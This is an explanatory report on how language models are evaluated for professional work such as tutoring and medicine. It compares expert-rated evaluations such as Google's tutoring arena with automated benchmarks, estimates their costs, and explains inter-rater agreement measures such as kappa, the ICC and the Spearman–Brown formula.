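# Expert ratings and automated benchmarks for testing language models in professional work

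## The two kinds of test and what each is meant to show

Language models are the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and office workers now use them, and anyone who plans to rely on one needs evidence that it does the job well. Evaluators gather this evidence in two main ways. In an expert-rated evaluation, professionals read or take part in conversations with a model, or read its work, and rate the quality. A stand-in is a cheaper automated test that takes the professionals' place. The most common stand-in is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can apply to any model.

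Researchers usually substitute a benchmark for expert ratings because of cost. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) tested how well models understand teaching. Researchers at Google had already asked experts to rate tutoring conversations, and in one round 228 experts produced 10,192 assessments of 2,360 conversations. Lelièvre and colleagues called this line of work promising and thorough, but wrote that the cost and difficulty made it "not possible to continually test a wide range of models in this way". They instead gave 97 models multiple-choice questions from Chilean teachers' exams.

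Smaller teams face the same constraint. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, observed a university team for twelve weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The team asked teaching specialists to rate whole conversations, which meant reading each one, deciding which criteria applied, giving a rating and justifying it. This proved too tedious to keep up, so developers took over the rating, alongside an automatic judge (a language model that marks another model's answers) that used criteria specialists had helped to write.

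### From an exam question to a classroom trial

Several tests, each more realistic than the last, fall between an exam question and a full trial with real pupils. A ten-year-old might add 1/2 and 1/3 and get 2/5 by adding the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. A good tutor might ask whether 2/5 is bigger or smaller than the original 1/2, so that the pupil notices something has gone wrong.

A multiple-choice benchmark would describe the mistake and list four possible responses, one of which is to ask for that comparison. The model picks a letter and a program checks it against the key. This shows whether the model recognises a good response when it is listed, but not whether it would have thought of the comparison unaided or how it would have put the question to a child.

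Without the answer options, the model has to write its own answer. The tester might ask what the pupil did wrong and compare the reply with a stored answer. This removes most of the lucky guesses, but it suits only questions with short, settled answers. Benchmark designers still rely heavily on such matching. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score.

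The question "What should the tutor say next?" has many good answers, so evaluators can't mark it with an answer key. Instead, they use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written by experts. For the fraction problem, the criteria might require that the reply point towards the error, leave the sum for the pupil to finish and use words a ten-year-old knows. This tests some actual teaching, but only a single message, since the pupil never responds.

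A simulated user can respond to the model under test. In tutoring, a language model plays the pupil while the model under test plays the tutor, so a tester can see what the tutor does when the first hint fails. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) ran more than 5,000 such conversations. In some, they deliberately gave the tutor the wrong diagnosis of the pupil's mistake, which would be irresponsible with a real struggling child. The method's weakness is that a simulated pupil can make a tutor look better than it is. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a review of 88 studies of tutoring with language models, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) list several ways this can happen, including fake confusion and knowledge of the answer that leaks into the pupil's replies.

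*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial on Eedi, an online mathematics platform for schools. Human tutors checked every message from LearnLM, a model that Google had adapted for teaching, before a pupil saw it. Their most frequent reason for changing a message was pacing, which accounted for 44.3% of edits. LearnLM would keep asking probing questions after the pupil had found the answer, and one tutor summed up the typical reaction as "Can I go now?" Each of those questions might well have passed a rubric applied to single messages, but experts can notice this kind of problem when they rate conversations with a person. They miss some of these problems when the person is a teacher playing a pupil, as in the learning arena that Google ran for *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025).

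The Eedi study was also a trial of real outcomes, the most realistic kind of test, because it measured what pupils could do afterwards. It involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. Pupils who got a question wrong received, at random, either a written hint or a chat with a tutor, and the tutor was either a human alone or LearnLM under human supervision. On a second try at the same question, 93.0% of pupils succeeded after a LearnLM session, 91.2% after a human one and 65.4% after a hint. On a harder measure, the first question of the next topic, 66.2% succeeded after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM sessions were better than human ones on this harder measure. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the plausible range for the difference ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

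The trial tested only LearnLM, with a human tutor checking every message, so it does not show how LearnLM would perform alone or compare with other models. It also did not follow pupils for long enough to measure what they remembered a year later.

### Validity, reliability and replicability

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so it is a property of the conclusion more than of the test. If a model picks the comparison question from the list of four, a tester can fairly conclude that the model recognises a good response to this mistake. The same score is much weaker evidence that the model will help the pupil.

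Nobody can observe teaching skill directly. Social scientists call such a quality a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts it with a person's height, which anyone can measure. Evidence about a construct has to be indirect. Models that score well on one test of teaching should tend to score well on others, and these scores should correlate less with scores on tests of unrelated abilities. Lelièvre and colleagues did not compare their exam scores with scores on general-knowledge benchmarks, and they acknowledged that they could not be sure how far they had isolated knowledge of teaching. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% of benchmark papers presented evidence that their tests measured the intended construct.

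A stand-in test needs a narrower property, predictive validity, which is how well scores on the cheaper test predict results on the fuller test it replaces. An evaluator measures this by running both tests on the same models and comparing the results. The fraction question has predictive validity if the models that do well on it are also the ones whose pupils go on to add fractions correctly, however artificial the question looks. A realistic test that hasn't been shown to predict the fuller test's results may be a worse stand-in.

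Reliability is how consistent a score would be across different raters, questions or runs. Runs matter because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Lelièvre and colleagues put their questions to eight models 20 times each, and the standard deviation of each model's accuracy was at most 0.43 percentage points. They also recalculated the scores on random resamples of the questions to account for which ones were chosen, and warned that the gap of less than one point between the top two models may not be meaningful. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

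A test is replicable if someone else can repeat it on a new model using the same procedure. Published questions and code make a benchmark replicable. A panel of teachers is harder to reassemble, and a teacher who has spent a year using better chatbots may mark more harshly.

A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a benchmark contains a hundred fraction sums by pupils, all of them wrong. A model that always replies "there is a mistake here" scores 100% on every run, but the tester doesn't know whether it can tell wrong sums from right ones. Lee and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in existing datasets. They asked five models to spot pupils' mistakes, first from the last message alone and then from the whole conversation. With the whole conversation, all five scored higher on two datasets where every pupil was wrong, but lower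 on a dataset with both right and wrong answers. The extra text had made the models more likely to call an answer wrong, which raised their scores on the datasets that contained only wrong answers.

The marking rule can also mislead. Lee and colleagues took 2,250 tutoring conversations, each ending with the simulated pupil attempting a new problem, and marked them under different rules. A program that looked for the exact expected answer passed 42.1% of the pupils. An automatic judge that accepted paraphrases and evidence of sound reasoning passed 81.3% of the same pupils. If the key is 5/6 and a pupil writes "five sixths", the program will fail that pupil every time. Human annotators largely agreed with the automatic judge on a smaller sample, which is a good reason to trust the higher figure more. But because the pupils were simulated, that figure is not evidence that a child has learned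 anything.

### Knowing how to teach, and teaching

Lelièvre and colleagues distinguish pedagogical knowledge from pedagogical practice. A model needs knowledge to choose the best teaching strategy from a list. Practice means using the strategy in a conversation, at the right moment, with a pupil who may resist it. In the fraction example, a model might correctly choose "ask the pupil to compare 2/5 with 1/2" in an exam but give the answer, 5/6, when a real pupil types "just tell me". The exam question does not test for this failure.

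There is good evidence that knowing a subject does not make a model a good tutor. *CSTutorBench* (2026) tests small models as programming tutors, partly on whether they give a hint instead of the solution. On that criterion, two general-purpose Qwen models scored 79% and 78%, while a Qwen model specialised in code scored 52%. In mathematics, *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) reports that models had become very good at solving problems and correcting errors but applied teaching principles inconsistently. Both results concern knowledge of the subject, whereas a benchmark of teachers' exam questions tests knowledge of how to teach. Whether models with that knowledge also teach well needs separate evidence.

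Lelièvre and colleagues did not test whether models that do well on the exam also teach well, but they gave two reasons to expect a link. Among human teachers, knowledge of teaching goes along with many practical measures of teaching quality. And a model that teaches well can probably answer questions about what it is doing. The second reason suggests that the exam is more useful for ruling models out than for picking the best one. If good tutors nearly always pass, then failing is strong evidence against a model, but passing is weaker evidence in its favor because a model may know the right move and not make it.

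The same distinction matters in medicine. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) describes medical exam questions as easy-to-run checks on the breadth of a model's factual knowledge, and matches the evidence a system needs to what the system is allowed to do. To explain what an MRI scan is, a system mainly needs to state the facts correctly and clearly. To advise whether a particular patient should have a scan, it must also weigh that patient's history and recognise when it is too uncertain to advise. High exam marks give some support for using a system to explain scans, but much less for using it to advise patients about having them.

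### Why evaluators need tests they can repeat

Models change faster than researchers can publish trials of them. The Eedi trial ran in May and June 2025. When the LearnLM Team and Eedi published the results that December, they advised anyone repeating the work to use a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lelièvre and colleagues found that the best exam score available for ten US cents per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) rose from 50% in April 2024 to 70% that November and 82% in June 2025. A school that chose the best model at that price in spring 2024 would have had good reason to choose again within a year.

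Buyers and regulators also have many models to compare. A buyer checking ten models twice a year needs twenty evaluations annually, and few could assemble a panel of experts for each. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a similar case for automated benchmarks in its January 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The agency acknowledged that these benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", but judged them particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, and it counted procurement specialists among the people who use the results. Elsewhere NIST has called fixed benchmark datasets "loose proxies for dynamic human interactive behavior". Its pilot programme, described in a November report (NIST, 2025), combined automated testing with field tests and red teaming, in which people try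 to make a system misbehave.

### What expert ratings stand in for

Expert ratings are also a substitute for the outcomes a school or hospital wants, such as pupils learning or patients getting better. An expert who rates a conversation highly is predicting those outcomes, usually without seeing them. An automated benchmark that reproduced expert ratings perfectly would therefore reproduce the experts' mistakes too.

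In tutoring, researchers have seldom checked whether the predicted learning happens. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues examined, 76 had evidence at least as strong as a judgement of teaching quality. Ten measured whether people learned, and one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the others did not set out to show learning, so these numbers show gaps in the evidence rather than failed studies. Still, the studies that did measure learning give reason for caution. One tutoring system in the review, Ruffle&Riley, engaged learners more than reading did but produced no significant short-term advantage in learning.

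To find out how well expert ratings predict learning, researchers would have to rate the conversations of several models and then test the pupils who took part in them. The Eedi trial came fairly close. Its tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with at most two characters changed, and the pupils did at least as well as those with human tutors, so high professional approval went along with good learning results. But the tutors repaired or replaced the messages they disliked before any pupil read them, so the trial cannot show whether those messages would have done any harm.

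## Running an expert-rated evaluation and counting its cost

In May 2025 Google asked two groups of about 200 educators each to compare five language models as tutors. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* describes the procedure in enough detail to estimate what a similar test would cost. An arena ranks models through match-ups in which a rater sees two models do the same task, without knowing which is which, and says which did better. The five models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-4o (the version of GPT-4o then running in the ChatGPT app).

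### How Google ran the arena

Google's team built 49 scenarios from teachers' suggestions, talks with education partners and uses the Gemini product team had identified. Each scenario specifies what kind of pupil an educator should play and what kind of tutor the model should be. *LearnLM* (2024), Google's report on an earlier evaluation, prints several such scenarios. In one, the pupil's Python program miscounts the letters in a sentence. The pupil gives minimal answers, asks no questions and wants a quick fix. The model's instructions are to keep its replies brief and to guide the pupil to a solution without giving it away.

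In the first stage, 189 educators played the role of pupils. Each worked through a scenario with one unnamed model and then repeated it with another. Both models received the same instructions and study materials and appeared in the same chat window. The educators held 2,666 conversations, which made 1,333 match-ups, or about seven per educator.

A second group of 206 educators and teaching specialists then read the transcripts. They rated each conversation against 25 statements, such as "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly", on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements covered five principles of good teaching: keeping the mental load manageable, getting pupils to take an active part, making them aware of their own thinking, arousing curiosity and adapting to the individual. Reviewers could mark a statement as not applicable, but had to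 say why. After rating both conversations in a pair, they said which tutor had taught better. On average, 3.2 reviewers judged each pair, and together they made 4,306 assessments.

Google had educators play students and other people judge the teaching, because the two roles conflict. An educator playing a bored teenager wants the homework finished, while a judge of teaching wants the teenager to do it. After a session with ChatGPT-4o, one participant wrote, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", and added that it was no good as a tutor. The role-players and the judges ranked the models differently. Separating the roles also lowers the cost of extra ratings, because any number of people can read and rate the same conversation.

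The role-players need checking too. In the 2024 round, each session began with a short training and a quiz, and educators had to keep every conversation going for at least ten messages. Reviewers first judged whether the "pupil" had stuck to the assigned character, and said yes for 93.2% of transcripts.

### Ranking models that never met

Excluding ties, reviewers judged Gemini the better tutor in 71.3% of its match-ups with Claude, 81.8% with GPT-4o, 74.2% with o3 and 61.0% with ChatGPT-4o. Five models make ten possible pairings, but the counts suggest Google ran only these four. An average of 6.8 educators played each scenario for each pairing, so 49 scenarios and four pairings give 1,333 match-ups. All ten pairings would have taken about 3,330.

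Google still ranked all five models, using a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength, *s*, and sets the probability that A beats B at *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). Two competitors that have both met a third can then be compared through it. Gemini's odds of beating GPT-4o were 81.8 to 18.2, or about 4.5 to 1, and its odds of beating Claude were about 2.5 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives Claude odds of about 1.8 to 1 over GPT-4o, or a 64% win rate, without requiring any reviewer to have compared those two directly.

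Google tested its own model, Gemini, against rivals, and Gemini won. Hiding the models' names and hiring outside educators helps to stop raters from favouring Gemini out of loyalty, but it can't correct for choices Google made before the rating began. The team that wrote the scenarios and the rubric, with advice from outside specialists, had also added the teaching abilities of its LearnLM model to Gemini. The same idea of good teaching therefore shaped both the model and the test, and a rival that taught well by another standard could have lost marks. This doesn't make the result wrong, but a school would have good reason to want someone else to repeat the test. The cost makes that difficult, and Google's researchers named the expense of expert ratings as a key limitation.

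### Why a new model needs new conversations

Someone who wants to add a sixth model can reuse the scenarios and the rubric but not the old conversations, because every message after the tutor's first depends on what that tutor said. In the fraction example, one tutor asks whether 2/5 is bigger or smaller than 1/2, and the pupil types "smaller". If a different tutor had asked the pupil to draw the two fractions, "smaller" would have made no sense as a reply.

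Chatbot Arena, a public platform for comparing models, sends the same message to both models at every turn. Google rejected this design for tutoring because it can't show how each model would lead a pupil through a whole conversation.

A tester could save some work by holding new conversations with only the new model and pairing them with stored conversations with Gemini. But then different people would have played the pupil with each model, and a reviewer might prefer a tutor only because it had the easier pupil. Stored conversations also go out of date as developers update their models. Developers updated every model in the comparison between Google's tests for *LearnLM* and the report's publication in December 2024.

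### A formula for the cost

The main costs of an arena fit into one line:

Cost = match-ups × (conversation time + reviews per match-up × review time) × hourly rate + set-up costs

Conversation time covers both conversations in a match-up. Set-up costs cover recruitment, training, the interface and quality checks. The formula leaves out the fees for running the models because they are small. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* puts the computing cost of a typical eight-turn tutoring session at half a US cent, at Gemini 2.0 Flash prices. A model a hundred times as expensive would add about a dollar to the cost of a match-up.

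The numbers of match-ups and reviews come from the arena. The times below are assumptions, though related studies suggest what is plausible. In Google's first study of AI tutors, *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), learners spent 45 minutes in an open-ended session with a tutor. One of the teaching specialists whom Szymanski and colleagues interviewed spent only 15 to 20 minutes at a time typing replies to a simulated lecturer, and got through two or three conversations before the repetition became tiring. The estimate here assumes a length between these, 20 minutes per conversation or 40 minutes per match-up. Slow models can increase this time, and educators in the arena complained that one of the five models paused for four or five minutes between messages.

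Review time can be estimated from the length of the transcripts. In the 2024 round, the tutors' messages alone averaged between 1,300 and 1,900 words per conversation, depending on the model. A reviewer reading two conversations at 240 words a minute would need about 13 minutes for the tutors' messages. Fifty ratings at 15 seconds each would take roughly as long again, and reading the pupils' messages and choosing a final preference would bring the total to about 30 minutes. Physicians in *ProMedical* (2026) also took about 30 minutes on average to compare two answers to a medical question and check them against detailed criteria. Each comparison in GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional work, took an hour or more.

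Published pay rates give a range for the last term. For its first study, Google recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and offered those who talked to the tutor £15 an hour plus £5 for finishing. Qualified educators may expect more. The Eedi researchers used £35.29 an hour, the average rate for online tutors in the UK, to calculate the cost of human tutoring.

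With these figures, the arena's conversations would take about 890 hours and its reviews about 2,150, or roughly 3,040 hours in total. That would cost £46,000 at £15 an hour or £107,000 at £35.29. The largest uncertainty is review time. The total would be about 1,970 hours if each review took 15 minutes and about 5,200 if each took an hour. These are estimates for a similar test, not Google's actual costs.

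Set-up costs are harder to estimate. Training 395 people for an assumed 20 minutes each would add only about 130 hours, but trained staff must also write scenarios, build an interface that hides the models' names and find the experts. Many research teams have avoided the expense by using fewer than ten experts or rating the conversations themselves. But small samples make differences harder to detect. In part of Google's first study, 33 learners rated one tutor and 27 rated another, and the two groups' answers differed significantly on only one of seven questions.

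### Other professions and longer timetables

Dividing the estimate by four gives about 760 paid hours for each pairing of two models. Their cost depends heavily on the profession. *CQA-Eval* (2025) hired physicians through the freelance website Upwork for $25 an hour. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) paid physicians $200 an hour in the US and $125 elsewhere, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for cancer specialists. At these prices, comparing two medical chatbots in an evaluation run like the tutoring arena would cost $19,000 with the freelancers, $152,000 with the US physicians and $380,000 with the most expensive cancer specialists. A tester therefore can't set a meaningful budget before deciding which experts to hire and where.

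Experts also have other jobs, so an evaluation can take much longer than the hours they are paid for. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing criteria for marking AI-written medical notes, or about two hours a week each. Google finished its arena in eleven days by spreading the work over nearly 400 people. Based on the assumed times, each would have worked for less than eight hours.

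### What each extra model adds

To add one model to the arena with the same precision, a tester would need about 333 match-ups against Gemini and about 1,080 assessments. At the assumed times, this would take the 760 hours above and cost between £11,000 and £27,000 at the two British rates. Reusing Gemini's stored conversations would save only about 110 of those hours, because reviewers would still have to read both halves of each match-up.

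An arena for the 97 models that Lelièvre and colleagues tested, with one as the common opponent for the other 96, would need about 32,000 match-ups and 103,000 assessments. This would take about 73,000 hours, or about 40 years for one person working full time, and cost between £1.1 million and £2.6 million.

The total grows even faster if experts compare every model with every other. With *k* models there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, because each model can be paired with *k* − 1 others and multiplying *k* by *k* − 1 counts every pair twice. Doubling the number of models therefore roughly quadruples the work.

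| Models | Pairings with one common opponent | Match-ups | Paid hours | Pairings if all models meet | Match-ups | Paid hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1,333 | 3,040 | 10 | 3,330 | 7,600 |
| 10 | 9 | 3,000 | 6,840 | 45 | 15,000 | 34,200 |
| 97 | 96 | 32,000 | 73,000 | 4,656 | 1.55 million | 3.5 million |

*Estimates assume 333 match-ups per pairing, 40 minutes of conversation per match-up and 30 minutes per review.*

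Using a common opponent is much cheaper, but it can be a poor way to choose between two similar models. Suppose a school is deciding between two inexpensive AI tutors that each beat Gemini only 5% of the time. Each would win about 17 of 333 match-ups, so a few lucky wins could reverse their order. The school would learn more by comparing the two directly. A tester with many models could also compare each one with a handful of opponents of similar strength, because the Bradley–Terry model can combine results from any set of pairings that links all the models. This avoids the quadratic growth, but each new model still needs hundreds of new ratings.

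*JHealthBench-L* (2026), by contrast, is an automated test that adapts HealthBench, a medical benchmark scored with rubrics, for use in Japan. Physicians received about 860,000 yen for an estimated 80 hours spent writing and reviewing its 80 new cases. An automatic judge then made 6,156 judgements for each model on the main test sets, typically at 7,300 an hour, so adding a model took it less than an hour. Fees for commercial models came to $60 in total, not counting computing in the researchers' own lab. The experts' time was a one-off cost, whereas in an arena it has to be paid for again with every model.

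### A lighter design for doctors' questions

Experts can work much faster when they don't have to hold or read a conversation. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked US physicians to compare answers from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, with answers from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The questions came from OpenEvidence, where other physicians had submitted them during their work. A typical question is what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass.

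Each physician saw questions from their own specialty, with answers from two unnamed systems side by side. They chose which answer was more accurate, more useful for clinical care, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete, and could rate the two about equal. Over six days in June 2026, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons covering 620 questions.

The median comparison took 127 seconds. The mean was 291.5 seconds because some took much longer, perhaps when a physician left the page open. All 1,156 comparisons therefore took between 41 hours, estimated from the median, and 94 hours, estimated from the mean. At an assumed $200 an hour, the ratings would cost between $8,000 and $19,000. To add a new model, evaluators could reuse the stored answers, since the questions are fixed, and collect about 500 new comparisons, as many as each general-purpose model received. Those would take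 physicians 18 to 41 hours, compared with 760 hours for a new tutor in the arena.

Much of this saving comes from leaving out conversation. The researchers excluded any question that a physician had asked partway through a chat, so the study can't show whether a system asks for missing details or corrects itself when challenged. The raters also had no patient in front of them, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an answer might score differently during real care. Without a rubric like the arena's, the ratings show which answer seemed more useful but give a developer little help in finding out why.

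Two minutes is also a short time to judge accuracy. The sample pair of answers in the paper runs to more than 500 words, which takes about two minutes just to read. If that length is typical, many physicians must have relied on what they already knew instead of looking anything up. The short time may also have favored longer answers. When Claude's answer was the longer of the pair, it won on accuracy 7.1 percentage points more often than it lost, but when it was the shorter, it lost 20.9 points more often than it won. The other general-purpose models showed the same pattern. Longer answers may have been better, but a reader in a hurry may also mistake detail for accuracy.

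The ratings of sources warrant particular caution because physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without citations, yet had to say which answer had the more authoritative sources. They could judge only by the guidelines or studies mentioned in the text. A separate group of physicians also saw the citations, and OpenEvidence's lead on this question was larger in that group.

Recruiting raters took effort that was easy to overlook in the slow design, and the fast design still required it. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) took part. Physicians who answer such an email may be unusually interested in AI. The participants agreed only moderately. When two of them rated the same pair, their ratings were within one point of each other on the five-point scale about three-quarters of the time.

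### Who paid for the physicians' ratings

OpenEvidence won more often than it lost on all five questions, by 24.7 percentage points on accuracy and 38.8 points on sources. The company had a direct interest in this result. It supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians.

The researchers, none of whom is affiliated with OpenEvidence, took several steps to limit its influence. They fixed their statistical plan in advance, analysed the data without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. They also checked whether the result depended on OpenEvidence's own customers. Its lead on accuracy was 22.6 points among physicians without an account, compared with 33.8 among account holders. On questions from HealthBench, the lead was 14.1 points. OpenEvidence still led in these checks, though by less, which is fairly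 good evidence that the physicians preferred its answers for reasons other than familiarity.

The choice of questions may matter more. Feng and colleagues discuss a study by Vishwanath and colleagues, published in the same month, which found the opposite, that general-purpose models outperformed specialised tools, including OpenEvidence. Its questions came from users of a hospital's version of ChatGPT. Twelve physicians from one institution scored each answer separately, and they are not known to have been matched to topics by specialty. The studies differ in so many ways that nobody can yet say which difference reversed the result. But in each study, the better-performing group included the product whose users had supplied the questions. Clinicians may well ask different tools different kinds of question, so a hospital would do better to collect a sample of its own staff's questions before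 paying anyone to rate the answers.

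## How far experts agree and how many ratings a comparison needs

Feng and colleagues found that two physicians' ratings were within one point of each other about three-quarters of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two people choosing at random on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time (13 of the 25 possible pairs of ratings). An evaluator needs a measure that corrects for chance agreement before deciding how many experts to hire.

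### Three measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same rating. Suppose two teachers each judge 100 tutor messages as acceptable or not. They both accept 80, both reject 4 and disagree on the other 16, of which each accepts 8. Their raw agreement is 84%. But each teacher accepts 88 messages, and two people who accepted 88% at random would agree on about 79% of them (0.88² + 0.12²).

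Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two teachers, kappa is (0.84 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If they had each accepted half the messages and still disagreed on 16, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. A raw agreement figure, such as the 71% among experts in GDPval, therefore means little without the chance level. Feng and colleagues reported a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 on four of their questions, but was only 0.09 when experts judged which answer was easier to verify.

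Kappas from different studies are hard to compare because researchers choose what counts as agreement. In *DIYHealth Suite* (2026), five raters ranked six answers to each health question, and kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.645 to 0.808, with ranks one place apart counted as agreement. A stricter definition would very probably have given lower figures.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated:

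ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(residual))

Here V(raters) is the variation from some raters being harsher overall, and V(residual) is everything else. Suppose one teacher gives four conversations 3, 4, 6 and 7, and a stricter colleague gives them 1, 2, 4 and 5. The variance is 3.33 for the conversations, 2 for the teachers and 0 for the residual, so the ICC is 3.33 / 5.33, or about 0.63. But the teachers rank the conversations identically, and a version of the ICC that leaves out V(raters) gives 1. That version is good enough for choosing the better of two tutors. Applying a pass mark requires the first version, which *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) uses for three reviewers' ratings of a maternal-health assistant.

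All these measures can mislead when the items hardly differ. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged, day by day, how far each model had recognised that a user was becoming delusional. A reliability coefficient was 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but below zero for four models that never left the first stage, even though the raters agreed most on those four. Because there were no real differences to detect, the few stray ratings made up nearly all the variation.

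### What extra raters add

Averaging several ratings cancels some of the raters' individual errors. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability *R* of an average of *m* ratings when a single rating has reliability *r*:

*R* = *m* × *r* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If one rating has a reliability of 0.4, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. Six ratings would raise it to 0.80 and nine to 0.86, so each extra rating adds less than the last.

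The formula can also convert the reliability of a panel's average into that of a single rating, which helps in comparing panels of different sizes. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five senior specialists scored reports that 16 models and 60 physicians had written on 60 real cases. The ICC for the panel's average was 0.94 on the Western diagnosis and 0.75 on instructions for taking the medicine. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four physicians rated AI-written health summaries. The ICC for their average was 0.65 on relevance, 0.42 on harm and −0.09 on whether the reasoning was justifiable. The table converts some of these results to single ratings and adds two other panels, one rating consultations in *A bilingual AI audiologist built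 through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) and one rating replies in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026).

| What the experts rated | One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in health summaries | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 23 |
| Mental health replies, all criteria | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 11 |
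| Audiology consultations, overall | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Western diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 2 |

*Estimates from the Spearman–Brown formula. The panel rating harm used an ICC that ignores harshness, so its figures are slightly flattering.*

Part of the gap comes from the criteria, because judging harm depends on how much risk a physician will tolerate, whereas a diagnosis can be plainly wrong. Narrow criteria seem to help. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two actors each played the patient in the same ten scenarios, and the researchers checked whether the physicians and two AI systems ranked in the same order both times. Total scores on rubrics written for each case reached 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Several broader ratings used for every case were less repeatable.

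Agreement also depends on which models are compared. One model that Xie and colleagues tested gave the same traditional diagnosis in 42 of the 60 cases, and experts can easily agree that such a model is worse than GPT-5. When the same panel rated only the human doctors, its ICC for prescriptions was 0.67, compared with 0.90 for the models. Agreement on two leading models will probably be nearer the lower figure. Similarly, Narayanswamy and colleagues attribute the result on justifiability to physicians' individual standards, but it could also mean that the summaries barely differed on that point.

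The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, but those of the three mental health experts were not. When one scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low, because they worked from different clinical frameworks. They agreed least on professional boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where a single rating had a reliability of 0.087. Averaging their scores produces a compromise that none of them supports. It would be better to publish each expert's scores separately, or to decide before rating starts which approach the product should follow.

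### Why physicians disagree on HealthBench

The best evidence on why experts disagree comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark marked with rubrics. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. For each judgement, a physician read a conversation, a model's reply and one criterion, and said whether the reply met the criterion. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, 94.1% of which had exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they marked 77% of criteria as met, chance alone would produce agreement about 65% of the time, and kappa works out at a little under 0.4.

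Borgohain and Mariathas then split the variance in the marks by source. The physician accounted for 2.4% and the criterion for 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% was at the level of the individual case. Physicians who are strict or lenient overall are therefore a minor problem, and removing the marks of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% includes real differences between replies as well as disagreement between physicians, because some replies meet a criterion and others don't, and the statistical model has no separate term for the case. The share due to disagreement can be roughly estimated. When two physicians split on a yes-or-no mark, the variance within that case is 0.5, so splits in 22% of cases give an average of 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 60% of it.

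The most useful finding is that disagreement was much higher when a question lacked information, but barely higher when the medical evidence was unsettled. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled many of the HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Disagreement was 28.0% where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Compared with questions with no uncertainty, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high with missing information and 1.01 times as high with medical uncertainty alone.

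A parent might ask how much paracetamol to give a child without mentioning the child's age or weight. One physician could fail a reply that gives a general dose range, while another could pass it as reasonable given the missing details. But if a medical question is unsettled, physicians can perhaps agree that a good reply should state that.

This suggests adding the missing details to a scenario before paying for more raters, though the gain may be modest because the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some scenarios have to stay incomplete to test whether the model asks for the information it needs. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30.0%. For those criteria, the rubric could state which question the model should ask.

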